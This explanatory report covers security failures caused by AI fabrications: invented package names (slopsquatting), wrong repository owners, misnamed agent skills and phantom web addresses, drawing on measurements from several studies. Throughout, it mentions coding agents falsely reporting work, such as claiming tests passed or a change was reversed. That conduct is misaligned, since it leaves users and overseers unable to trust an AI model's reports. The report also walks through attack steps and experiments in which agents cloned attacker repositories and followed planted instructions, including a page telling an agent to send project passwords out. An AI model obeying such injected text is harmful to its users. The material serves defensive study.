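# Security failures from fabricated AI outputs, and checking outputs against sources before release

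## How invented content becomes a security failure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes invent names, records and statements. This was mainly an accuracy problem when the programs only wrote text for people to read. It becomes a security problem when a person or a piece of software acts on the invented content and causes damage.

A developer might ask a coding assistant that can run commands by itself to add support for a data format. The assistant then runs a command to download and install a software package. The model produced the package's name because it resembles the names of real packages, but no legitimate author ever published a package under it. An attacker who had sent many similar requests to the same model saw the name come up repeatedly and published a package under it. The install command therefore succeeds, and the attacker's code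 runs on the developer's machine with whatever access the assistant had. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this route and its possible consequences, including stolen data and the compromise of other systems in the development pipeline. The paper presents this as a threat model, a reasoned account of what an attacker could do, rather than a record of an incident.

### Terms

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text which continuations are probable, and writes by choosing one small piece of text at a time. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides training into three stages: pretraining on unlabelled text, fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards answers that people prefer.

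An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its outputs can cause actions such as installing software or sending messages. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool name and arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out. For example, a call might name a file-reading tool and give a file path as its argument. The model generates the path as it generates any other text, so a correctly formatted call can name a file that doesn't exist.

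A registry is a public catalogue, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which people and agents install software by name. PyPI holds more than 700,000 packages, according to Liu and colleagues. Retrieval means fetching documents or records from outside the model to inform or test an output.

Fabrication is content that a model presents as real or true although it corresponds to nothing real or has no evidence to support it. Researchers mostly call it hallucination, and distinguish output that contradicts a source the model was given from output that invents facts about the world. Liu and colleagues call the first a faithfulness error and the second a factuality error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and give an example of each. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered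 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained the word. When they asked for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A checker can catch the miscount using the question alone, but needs a record from outside the conversation to catch the wrong birthday. An invented package name is also a factuality error, so rereading the developer's request would not reveal it.

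### Why models fabricate, and how often

Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even when the training data contain none. Their argument turns generation into a sorting task. Imagine a pile of candidate outputs, half of them valid and half random errors. Any language model can sort the pile: count an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor, which depends on how often it sorts wrongly:

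generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous outputs, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and their true total probability. Both corrections are small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Spelling errors are rare because spelling follows patterns that make it easy to sort valid outputs from erroneous ones, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

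Package names probably fall between the two. Naming conventions make plausible names easy to compose, but which of those names someone has registered is largely arbitrary.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual way of grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. If the grader subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human feedback also discourages abstaining, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

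*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof concerns the model by itself, across every possible question. An outside program can still compare one narrow type of output with a complete list. Liu and colleagues start from the fact that the names in a registry form a finite list, so a program can always decide whether a given name is on it.

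Current hallucination rates depend heavily on what is counted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a factual recall benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so its rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of those it didn't get right. A model can also get a low rate by declining often, as does LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that ranks third at 8%.

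A more accurate model can also be less likely to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer. On an older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But the newer model also answered 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. Anthropic reported the same trade-off for Claude Mythos 5.1. On questions it must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

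Web access reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 multi-turn conversations in law, research, medicine and coding, found that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Neither figure estimates the error rate in everyday work, because the questions are hard by design and newer models have replaced Opus 4.5.

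### Three conditions for a security failure

A fabrication becomes a security failure only when something acts on the output, nothing checks it first, and the action can do harm, so none of these percentages is a rate of security failures. Removing any one of these conditions would have changed the outcome of the opening case. If the assistant had only displayed the install command, a person would still have had to run it. If a program had compared the package name with a list approved by the developer's company, it would have blocked the command. If the command had run in an isolated environment without credentials or network access, there would have been little for the attacker's code to steal.

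Invented content can become a security failure when either a person or software acts on it. For example, a user may copy a command from a chat window into a terminal. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) trace the risks of coding agents to the shift from suggestion to execution. Some tools still have a developer review the output before it changes the code, while others change code or infrastructure before anyone looks. Al Hasan and Biswas add that developers routinely accept plausible-looking code without fully understanding its effects. A person who reads the output may therefore still fail to check it.

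Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and confirmed 547 safety failures of all kinds. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity, and 101 led to a security breach. Only one involved an invented package; far more involved false reports of work. This is weak evidence that the attack in the opening case is rare, because users report only the problems they notice, and an install containing an attacker's code can appear to succeed normally.

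Without an attacker, many invented package names are harmless because the registry has no such package. The install command returns an error, and the developer loses a few minutes. But an attacker who can predict the name can register it, so that the same command installs the attacker's code. This practice is called slopsquatting. Liu and colleagues point out that models often repeat a small set of invented names, so an attacker can query popular models at scale, collect the frequent inventions and register them.

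Attackers benefit from scale. If an invented name appears in one answer out of ten thousand, a single developer may never see it, but a million requests would produce it about a hundred times, and an attacker would need to register the name only once to cover them all.

An attacker can predict a fabrication only if it repeats, though. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday in three attempts, which would have left an attacker little to prepare for. The fabrications most open to this kind of exploitation recur across users, and an outsider can make them real by registering the invented name.

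### Prompt injection and ordinary bugs

In prompt injection, an attacker plants hostile text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. Fabricated content originates in the model, in response to an innocent request from the developer, so a filter on incoming text cannot catch it. Al Hasan and Biswas, whose incidents all come from ordinary use, also conclude that defences against adversarial prompts are not enough.

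A fabrication can nevertheless lead to a prompt injection. Suppose an agent looking for documentation makes up a plausible web address on a phantom domain, meaning an invented domain that an attacker has registered or could register. In this case an attacker has registered it, and the page the agent fetches contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside server. Once the agent reads the page, the attack is a prompt injection, but the attacker never had to send the agent a link. An invented package can deliver an injection in the same way if the agent reads its documentation. A defence that distrusts links from strangers but trusts addresses the agent generated itself would miss both attacks.

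Code with an ordinary bug, unlike code with a fabrication, refers only to things that exist. Al Hasan and Biswas classify calling a real function with its arguments in the wrong order as misuse, and calling a function that the library never contained as hallucination. Gao and colleagues note that both can appear as wrong output, and they reserve "hallucination" for output that is confident and unfounded. For someone building a check, a more practical test is whether there is a record where the item should appear. A library's documentation will show that a function is missing, but no comparable list will show that a working database query lets an attacker insert commands. Finding that flaw takes testing or review.

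### Four kinds of fabrication, and what release means for each

A release check holds an output until it has been compared with a source. Release can mean showing the output to a user, passing it to a tool that executes it, or sending it to another agent. The comparison needed depends on the kind of fabrication. One of the outside resources in the table is a skill, a downloadable bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can use to learn one task.

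| Kind of fabrication | Example | What release means |
|---|---|---|
| Names of outside resources: packages, code repositories, skills, web addresses | An install command for a package that no legitimate author has published | Execution, when the agent installs the package or opens the address; display, when a user reads the name and may copy it |
| Inputs to the agent's own tools | A file operation on a home directory that does not exist on the user's machine, from the incidents of Al Hasan and Biswas | Execution, when the surrounding software carries out the tool call |
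| Reports of work done | A claim to have reversed a configuration change that is still in place, from the same incidents | Display to the user, or passing to another agent that plans its next step on the report |
| Statements of fact | A wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which all three models that Kalai and colleagues asked produced | Display to the user, or passing to another agent that uses the statement as a premise |

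The same text can be displayed at one point in a session and executed at another. A developer who sees a package name in a chat reply may still look it up, but once the name is in a tool call, installation is the next step. Some execution failures are also harder to notice than others. A path to a missing directory usually returns an error, but an invented customer number may happen to belong to a real customer. The call then succeeds, and the agent reads or changes the wrong person's record, with no attacker involved.

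A fabricated output can also cause harm when one agent passes it to another. An agent that receives the report "all tests passed" cannot tell from that sentence whether the tests ran. If the tests never ran and the agent publishes the software, it has acted on a fabrication that no person has seen. A check applied only to outputs shown to users would not have examined the report.

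## Invented software packages

An attacker can carry out slopsquatting without breaking into anything. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides the attack into six steps, following the threat model that Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) set out in *We Have a Package for You!*:

1. The attacker puts coding questions to one or more language models and notes which of the recommended packages do not exist.
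2. The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI or npm under each of those names.
3. Later, a developer puts a similar question to the same model or a related one.
4. The model writes code that refers to the invented name.
5. The developer's package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

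The attacker needs no special access to the model or the registry. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Publishing is free, so the attacker pays only for the model queries in step 1, which Churilov puts at about $1,160 for a search through some 200,000 answers.

The attacker doesn't control two of the steps: the model has to invent the same name again, and the developer has to install the package without finding out who published it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a GitHub page that imitates a legitimate project, so a quick look may not expose the attacker. Checking only that the name is in the registry won't catch the package either once the attacker has published it.

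Sometimes the developer supplies the wrong name, perhaps from memory or a web page, and the model accepts it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a request for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 treated it as real. In another test, MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives a developer less reason to look the package up.

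### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Typosquatting and dependency confusion are both older than coding assistants. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typing error. In dependency confusion, the attacker learns the name of a package that a company uses only internally and publishes a public package under the same name, which the company's package manager may fetch by mistake. Slopsquatting requires neither a typing error nor knowledge of a company's internal names.

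npm defends against typosquatting by refusing new names that are too similar to existing ones, as Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?*, a guide from the security company Aikido Security. This works less well against invented names, because most of them don't resemble a real name that closely. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% of the names were one or two changes away, and 48.6% were at least six away. They also found that 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages, which are in a different registry.

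### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

Lanyado (2023) described the attack in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, two years before it got its current name. Lanyado asked ChatGPT common programming questions and checked whether the packages it recommended had been published. ChatGPT recommended at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and more than 80 of 227 questions about Python.

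Lanyado then simulated the attack. Lanyado asked ChatGPT a question, and it recommended an npm package that did not exist. Lanyado published a package under that name that only reported a few details about the machine it ran on. When Lanyado, now playing the victim, asked the same question, ChatGPT recommended the same name. The word "slopsquatting" for this kind of attack came into use in 2025. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits it to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

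Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow, along with tasks that a model had written from the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the original task. A name counted as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of all packages on PyPI or npm.

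The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. On average, the commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open-source models invented 21.7%. Models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%). The true rates may have been higher, because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would have been on the list of existing packages and counted as real.

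To measure recurrence, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times. In 39% of cases it never came back. An attacker can therefore find out which invented names recur reliably by repeating each prompt a few times.

Limiting the models to their more probable continuations, which should remove random slips, slightly raised the rate of invention. When a name recurs this reliably, it is probably among the model's most likely continuations. Only 133 of the invented Python names, or 0.17%, matched packages that had been removed from PyPI, so deleted packages explain few of the inventions. 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker would usually have needed to know which model the victims used.

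### Five newer models

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The results below come from version 4 of the paper, published in November 2026, which replaces the numbers in all earlier versions.

Churilov reports both the share of package references that are invented (the rate per mention) and the share of all answers that contain at least one invented reference (the rate per generation). Suppose 40 of 100 answers mention 80 packages between them, and the other 60 mention none. If four of the 80 are invented and they appear in three answers, the rate is 5% per mention and 3% per generation.

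| Model | Per mention | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Per generation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

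GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, which lowers its rate per generation because those answers contain no invented packages. About 3.1% of its answers with code contained an invented package, which would put it in the middle of the five models. Estimating how many answers a release check would have to stop requires the rate per generation, while comparing with the 2024 results requires the rate per mention.

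From that comparison, Churilov concludes that leading models now invent packages at about the rate commercial models did in 2024, between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with public weights, is no longer far behind the others. Churilov did not test smaller open models, which may still have rates like those of 2024, or agents that can search a registry before they answer.

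The two studies shared prompts but collected package names differently. Churilov took names from install commands and from the import statements that code uses to load packages, and did not ask the models to list packages. Install commands appeared in only 7% of the outputs that Spracklen and colleagues collected, so most of their names came from asking models to list packages. The 2024 prompts have also been public since January 2025, and newer models may have trained on them, which would make the 2026 rates too low.

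All five models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript packages, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's naming is harder to imitate because it mixes several conventions, but the different way of collecting names could also have contributed. Across all models, the rate per mention was about 2–3% on popular Stack Overflow questions and about 5% on tasks written by a model, so an attacker looking for invented names would do better with the model-written tasks.

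### Why the earlier figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6–6.1% per mention, about a quarter higher than the corrected rates. In those versions, Churilov compared names with package lists from 2025, so packages published after the lists but before the test were counted as invented. For version 4, Churilov looked the names up in the live registries and compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. A name now counts as invented if no package existed under it when the model wrote it, even if someone has registered it since.

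Import names made a larger difference. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programs import the package scikit-learn as sklearn. The earlier versions treated import names as package names, so they could count a real package as invented when its import name wasn't in the registry.

Across the five models, the corrections reduced the number of invented mentions by one fifth, from 7,955 to 6,363. Of the 1,592 mentions removed, 906 were import names of real packages, 299 referred to packages that already existed, and 305 were names that no registry would accept. Most of the rest were names whose status Churilov could not determine.

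An import name stays in the count if a model also used it in an install command, because that command would fetch whatever someone had registered under that name. The same distinction matters for a release check, because stopping an agent whenever an import name is missing from PyPI would sometimes stop correct code, while a missing name in an install command is a security risk.

The correction is probably incomplete, because Churilov used a table of about 1,157 common import names and rarer names still count as inventions. This may inflate the Python rates in particular, since JavaScript code normally imports a package under its registry name.

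### Names that all five models invent

All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all four companies' models without knowing which model a victim used.

Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. The first is that every company trains on much the same public text, including tutorials and forum posts that often refer to a package by an informal name or an import name. The second is that models overextend naming conventions. For example, the Ember project has modules whose names look like those of npm packages, but it ships them only inside its main package.

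Attackers cannot register all of the 104 names. Four of the npm names are in Ember's namespace, where outsiders cannot publish, and the security company Socket judged the other 12 registrable. PyPI's security team found 41 registrable names on Churilov's earlier, longer list but did not identify them, so it is unknown how many names on the corrected list can be registered on PyPI. Of the 104 names, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap for these names, and a registry's rule against similar names may block some of them.

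### How much exploitation there is

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On April 30, 2026, Churilov accidentally uploaded the list of shared names to a public repository, one day after sending it privately to PyPI and Socket, and it stayed public until November 7. The other invented names had never been public, so they could serve as a comparison group.

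Over about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) were registered. These included 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, which are almost equal proportions. The main comparison matched published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. In that comparison, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered.

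This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups of this size, the study could reliably have detected a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%. The list may also have reached few people. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository.

The 1.1% is not a rate of attacks either, because researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

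The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had put its own placeholders under its 13 names. The overlap does not show that attackers took these names from a model, because they can also arrive at plausible names by guessing or typosquatting.

The same uncertainty affects reports of larger campaigns. Koi Security (2025) found 126 malicious npm packages, downloaded more than 86,000 times, in a campaign it named PhantomRaven. The packages looked harmless in the registry but fetched code from the attacker's server during installation and then stole credentials. Koi attributes the names to slopsquatting because many are shortened forms of real ones, such as unused-imports for eslint-plugin-unused-imports. But Koi published no model output containing the names, and Durnas,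 who also discusses unused-imports, concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the attackers intended. Endor Labs' *The Return of PhantomRaven* later identified 88 more packages in three new waves.

Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports a still larger campaign that put almost 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The code in each package ran when a project imported it, without an installation script, so the common precaution of turning off such scripts would not have stopped it. The report links the campaign to hallucinations because the package names are plausible, which is again an argument from resemblance.

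### Two names that spread

Two cases give better evidence of what happens after a model invents a name, because researchers registered the names themselves and tracked the downloads. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Lanyado, 2024) describes a Python package called huggingface-cli that models kept recommending. The AI company Hugging Face has a command-line tool with that name, but developers install it through a different package. Lanyado published an empty package as huggingface-cli and a control package under a meaningless name to show how many downloads came from automated scanners.

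Lanyado counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months and found the wrong install command in the instructions for a research project at Alibaba. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the downloads at more than 15,000 and says it is unclear whether generated code caused them. Someone who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed the wrong command, and others could have copied it from Alibaba's page. Still, the experiment showed that a stranger who registered the name could reach thousands of machines, whether a model or a person first made the mistake.

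*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes the second case. In October 2025 a developer added 47 agent skills written by a language model to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two instructed agents to run an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name seems to combine two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories, almost all direct copies of the original. Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, then registered the name with an empty package, which keeps attackers from using it.

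The skills called the package through npx, a command that downloads a package if necessary and then runs it. npx asks for confirmation first, but an agent with permission to run commands can answer yes by itself. Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because scanners and mirror sites fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package usually stop after that, but this one had 12 more over the next five days, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills.

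That is plausible, but download counts don't show who ran the command, and some of the 12 could have come from people or automated builds. Nobody was harmed, and there is no sign that an attacker had noticed the name. The case removes one assumption of the six-step attack, that a model must invent the name again for each victim. One invention was enough here because people copied the file that contained it.

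## Invented repositories, agent skills and web addresses

Models also invent code repositories, agent skills and web addresses. Any of these can lead to a prompt injection. A single agent can make up a name, fetch what an attacker has published under that name and carry out the attacker's instructions, while the user sees only that a task is in progress.

### Repositories under the wrong owner

A GitHub address contains the owner's username and the repository's name, but people usually remember only the repository's name. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to clone (download a copy of) librepods. The request doesn't include the owner's username, kavishdevar, so the assistant has to supply it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the resulting attack HalluSquatting. The attacker picks a popular project, finds out which username models tend to guess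 for its owner, registers that username and creates a repository with the project's name under it.

The researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without any assistant software. They asked each model 100 times for a command to clone each of 15 named projects. Ten projects dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's list of trending repositories, and the other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never named the right owner.

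Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, because the only recent projects that a model got right were older than its training cutoff. Popularity may also contribute, since each of the old projects had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. Newer models will probably have the projects of 2025 in their training data, but the same problem will arise with projects that become popular after their training ends.

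Many wrong guesses are useless to an attacker because the guessed owner already exists, so nobody else can publish under that username. The developer may still receive the wrong code. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the models named an owner that nobody had registered. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% by project.

The models often used the project's name as the owner, as in deeptutor/deeptutor. All six made this mistake, so an attacker could register the name of each new trending project as a username without querying a model. Spira and colleagues estimate that registering the best single username would match between 9% and 35% of the wrong answers about a project.

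The surrounding software also affects the result. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, produced a usable address in 57% of its runs on the recent projects, and 82% of those addresses were wrong. Assistants rarely gave the wrong owner when they searched the web before cloning, but whether they searched depended on the model and the wording of the request.

### From a wrong address to a followed instruction

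Spira and colleagues tested the whole attack on the librepods project. Five of the six models gave its address as librepods/librepods in 76–87% of their answers. GitHub had no user called librepods, so the researchers registered the name. They then asked six coding assistants to clone the project, 20 times in each configuration. They counted how often the assistant fetched their repository and how often it then followed test instructions in the files.

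| Assistant | Model | Fetched the researchers' repository | Also followed the instructions | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
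| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 45% |

Assistants with similar overall rates can have different weaknesses. Copilot Chat fetched the wrong repository in only seven runs but followed the instructions in all seven. Cursor CLI fetched it in 17 runs and followed the instructions in six. Some assistants read and acted on the project's documentation immediately after cloning, while others did so only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

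Four successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the assistants. Every run also used the same project, and the models named the same wrong owner for it unusually often. The attack would reach fewer users of a project if the models' guesses about its owner varied more.

The researchers used benign stand-ins to avoid harming anyone. In their ethics section, they describe the public repository as a harmless copy of librepods and write that they added the test instructions only to copies on their own machine. In their description of the experiment, however, they write that they briefly placed the instructions in the registered repository. They deleted the repository afterwards. They did not test whether GitHub would have detected and removed a malicious one.

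### Skill names that assistants change

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, installs skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub, which had more than 56,000 skills when Spira and colleagues ran their tests. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for software. When a user asks for "skill vetter", the assistant has to infer the identifier, skill-vetter.

OpenClaw never chose skill-vetter in 40 attempts with four models, although it was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub. In 38 attempts it chose the identifier vetter, which nobody had registered, and in the other two it chose a different existing skill. Spira and colleagues suggest that the models drop the word "skill" because it appears throughout ClawHub's installation guide, which OpenClaw reads before each install.

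A user who copies the display name from the marketplace page can have the same problem. The skill "DuckDuckGo Web Search" has the identifier ddg-web-search, but the assistant used duckduckgo-web-search in all ten attempts. Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 attempts produced an unregistered identifier. The rate for the whole marketplace is probably lower, because the researchers selected skills whose names were likely to cause these errors.

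Spira and colleagues then tested the full attack on OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, with ten runs for each combination of assistant, model and type of attack. Overall success ranged from 40% to 100%, and seven of the ten combinations reached 100%. The lowest rate came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused.

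Each overall rate is the product of two separately measured rates. The researchers first counted how often an assistant fetched a harmless copy of the skill from ClawHub. They then altered the skill on their own machine and counted how often the assistant followed the added instructions. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

The altered skills never passed through ClawHub's security checks. ClawHub told the researchers that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because it scans skills and blocks malicious releases. Spira and colleagues cite other research in which simple techniques got past such scanners, and a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

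Several companies told the researchers that they do not treat the problem as a vulnerability. GitHub replied that people may create repositories under any available name and that the risk comes from the assistants. Anthropic replied that its programme excludes hallucinations and that the assistants were other companies' products. OpenClaw treats a skill as trusted once the user installs it. ClawHub did accept that altered names are a risk and was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. Anyone who deploys an agent should therefore not count on another company to stop the agent from using a wrong name.

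### How often models invent skill names

In those tests the user already knew which skill to install. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, studied users who describe a need and ask for a recommendation. They gave 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four of which were models by themselves and eight of which were agents. They took 5,000 prompts from questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News, and made the other 10,000 from the descriptions of popular published skills, so that each of those had a correct answer. They counted a name as invented if they could not find a skill with that name in the registries or on GitHub.

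Every configuration invented names, at rates ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the agent OpenCode running the small model Ministral-3 8B. The average was 29.4% on the prompts made from skill descriptions and 43.1% on the real developer questions. Many of the real questions had no matching skill, so the right response was to recommend nothing.

GPT-5.4-mini had a low rate of invented names when tested alone, but it invented 23.3% of the names it gave inside OpenCode and 25.5% inside OpenClaw. A developer who chooses a model by its standalone score could therefore underestimate the rate in the finished agent.

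Eleven of the 12 configurations could search the web, and the researchers instructed them to search before recommending anything, but this did not prevent the inventions. Many invented names describe a task, such as file-system-operations, or belong to other software, such as ublock-origin, a browser extension. A web search for either phrase finds plenty of relevant pages, but they don't show that a skill with that name exists. Giving models a list of real skill names worked much better in the same study.

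### Distinct names and individual recommendations

Yuan and colleagues calculated their rates by counting each distinct name once per configuration, however often the configuration recommended it. Suppose an agent recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented skills once each. Invented skills make up 91% of its distinct names (10 of 11) but only 10% of its recommendations (10 of 100). If it instead recommended ten real skills once each and one invented skill 90 times, invented skills would make up 9% of distinct names and 90% of recommendations.

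An attacker needs the number of distinct invented names to decide how many to register, but estimating how many outputs a release check will hold requires the share of recommendations that are invented. The results for the agent Claude Code show why the second figure can't be inferred from the first. It made no recommendation for 90.9% of the prompts and named only 234 distinct skills across the remaining 1,365 or so. Of those skills, 81 (34.6%) were invented, but the invented share of its recommendations could be much higher or lower, depending on which names it repeated.

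Yuan and colleagues report one result as a share of what they call events. They found 410 names that at least two configurations had invented, which made up 7.2% of the 5,669 distinct invented names and 15.3% of the 6,212 events. The other 5,259 names account for almost exactly 5,259 events, so an event seems to mean that a configuration produced a name at least once. If so, a name that one configuration recommended 50 times still counts as one event, and the 15.3% does not measure how often users would see the shared names.

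These totals also conflict with the results for the individual configurations, which add up to 18,338 invented names. If only 410 of the 5,669 distinct names were shared, the sum would be lower, even if all 12 configurations had invented every shared name. The figures on sharing may come from a smaller part of the data, and they deserve less trust than the separate rates.

### Which invented skill names recur

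To measure repetition, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven configurations. For each prompt, they found the invented name that each configuration produced most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in all ten runs in 53% of cases. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, repeated their most common invention only 1.5 to 2.0 times, so an attacker would find their invented names harder to predict. Some names also recurred across models, such as classification-model-builder, which six models invented.

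An attacker who had registered the 500 most common invented names in advance would have controlled the skills behind 57% of all invented recommendations across the seven configurations.

That share would probably be smaller for new questions. Yuan and colleagues collected the names and measured their coverage on the same 500 prompts, so the attacker's list amounts to one name per prompt. The result mostly reflects how often a model repeats itself when asked the same question again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 names covered 96% of the invented recommendations in the repetition test, but the model invented 2,982 distinct names across the full set of 15,000 prompts.

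The researchers also tested whether an agent would install a skill whose name it had invented. They published a harmless placeholder skill named classification-model-builder and gave Claude Code, running in an isolated environment, a prompt that reliably produced that name. Claude Code recommended the skill, and when the researchers told it to install it, it found the placeholder on GitHub and did so. The trial did not measure how many users would accept such a recommendation.

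### Invented web addresses

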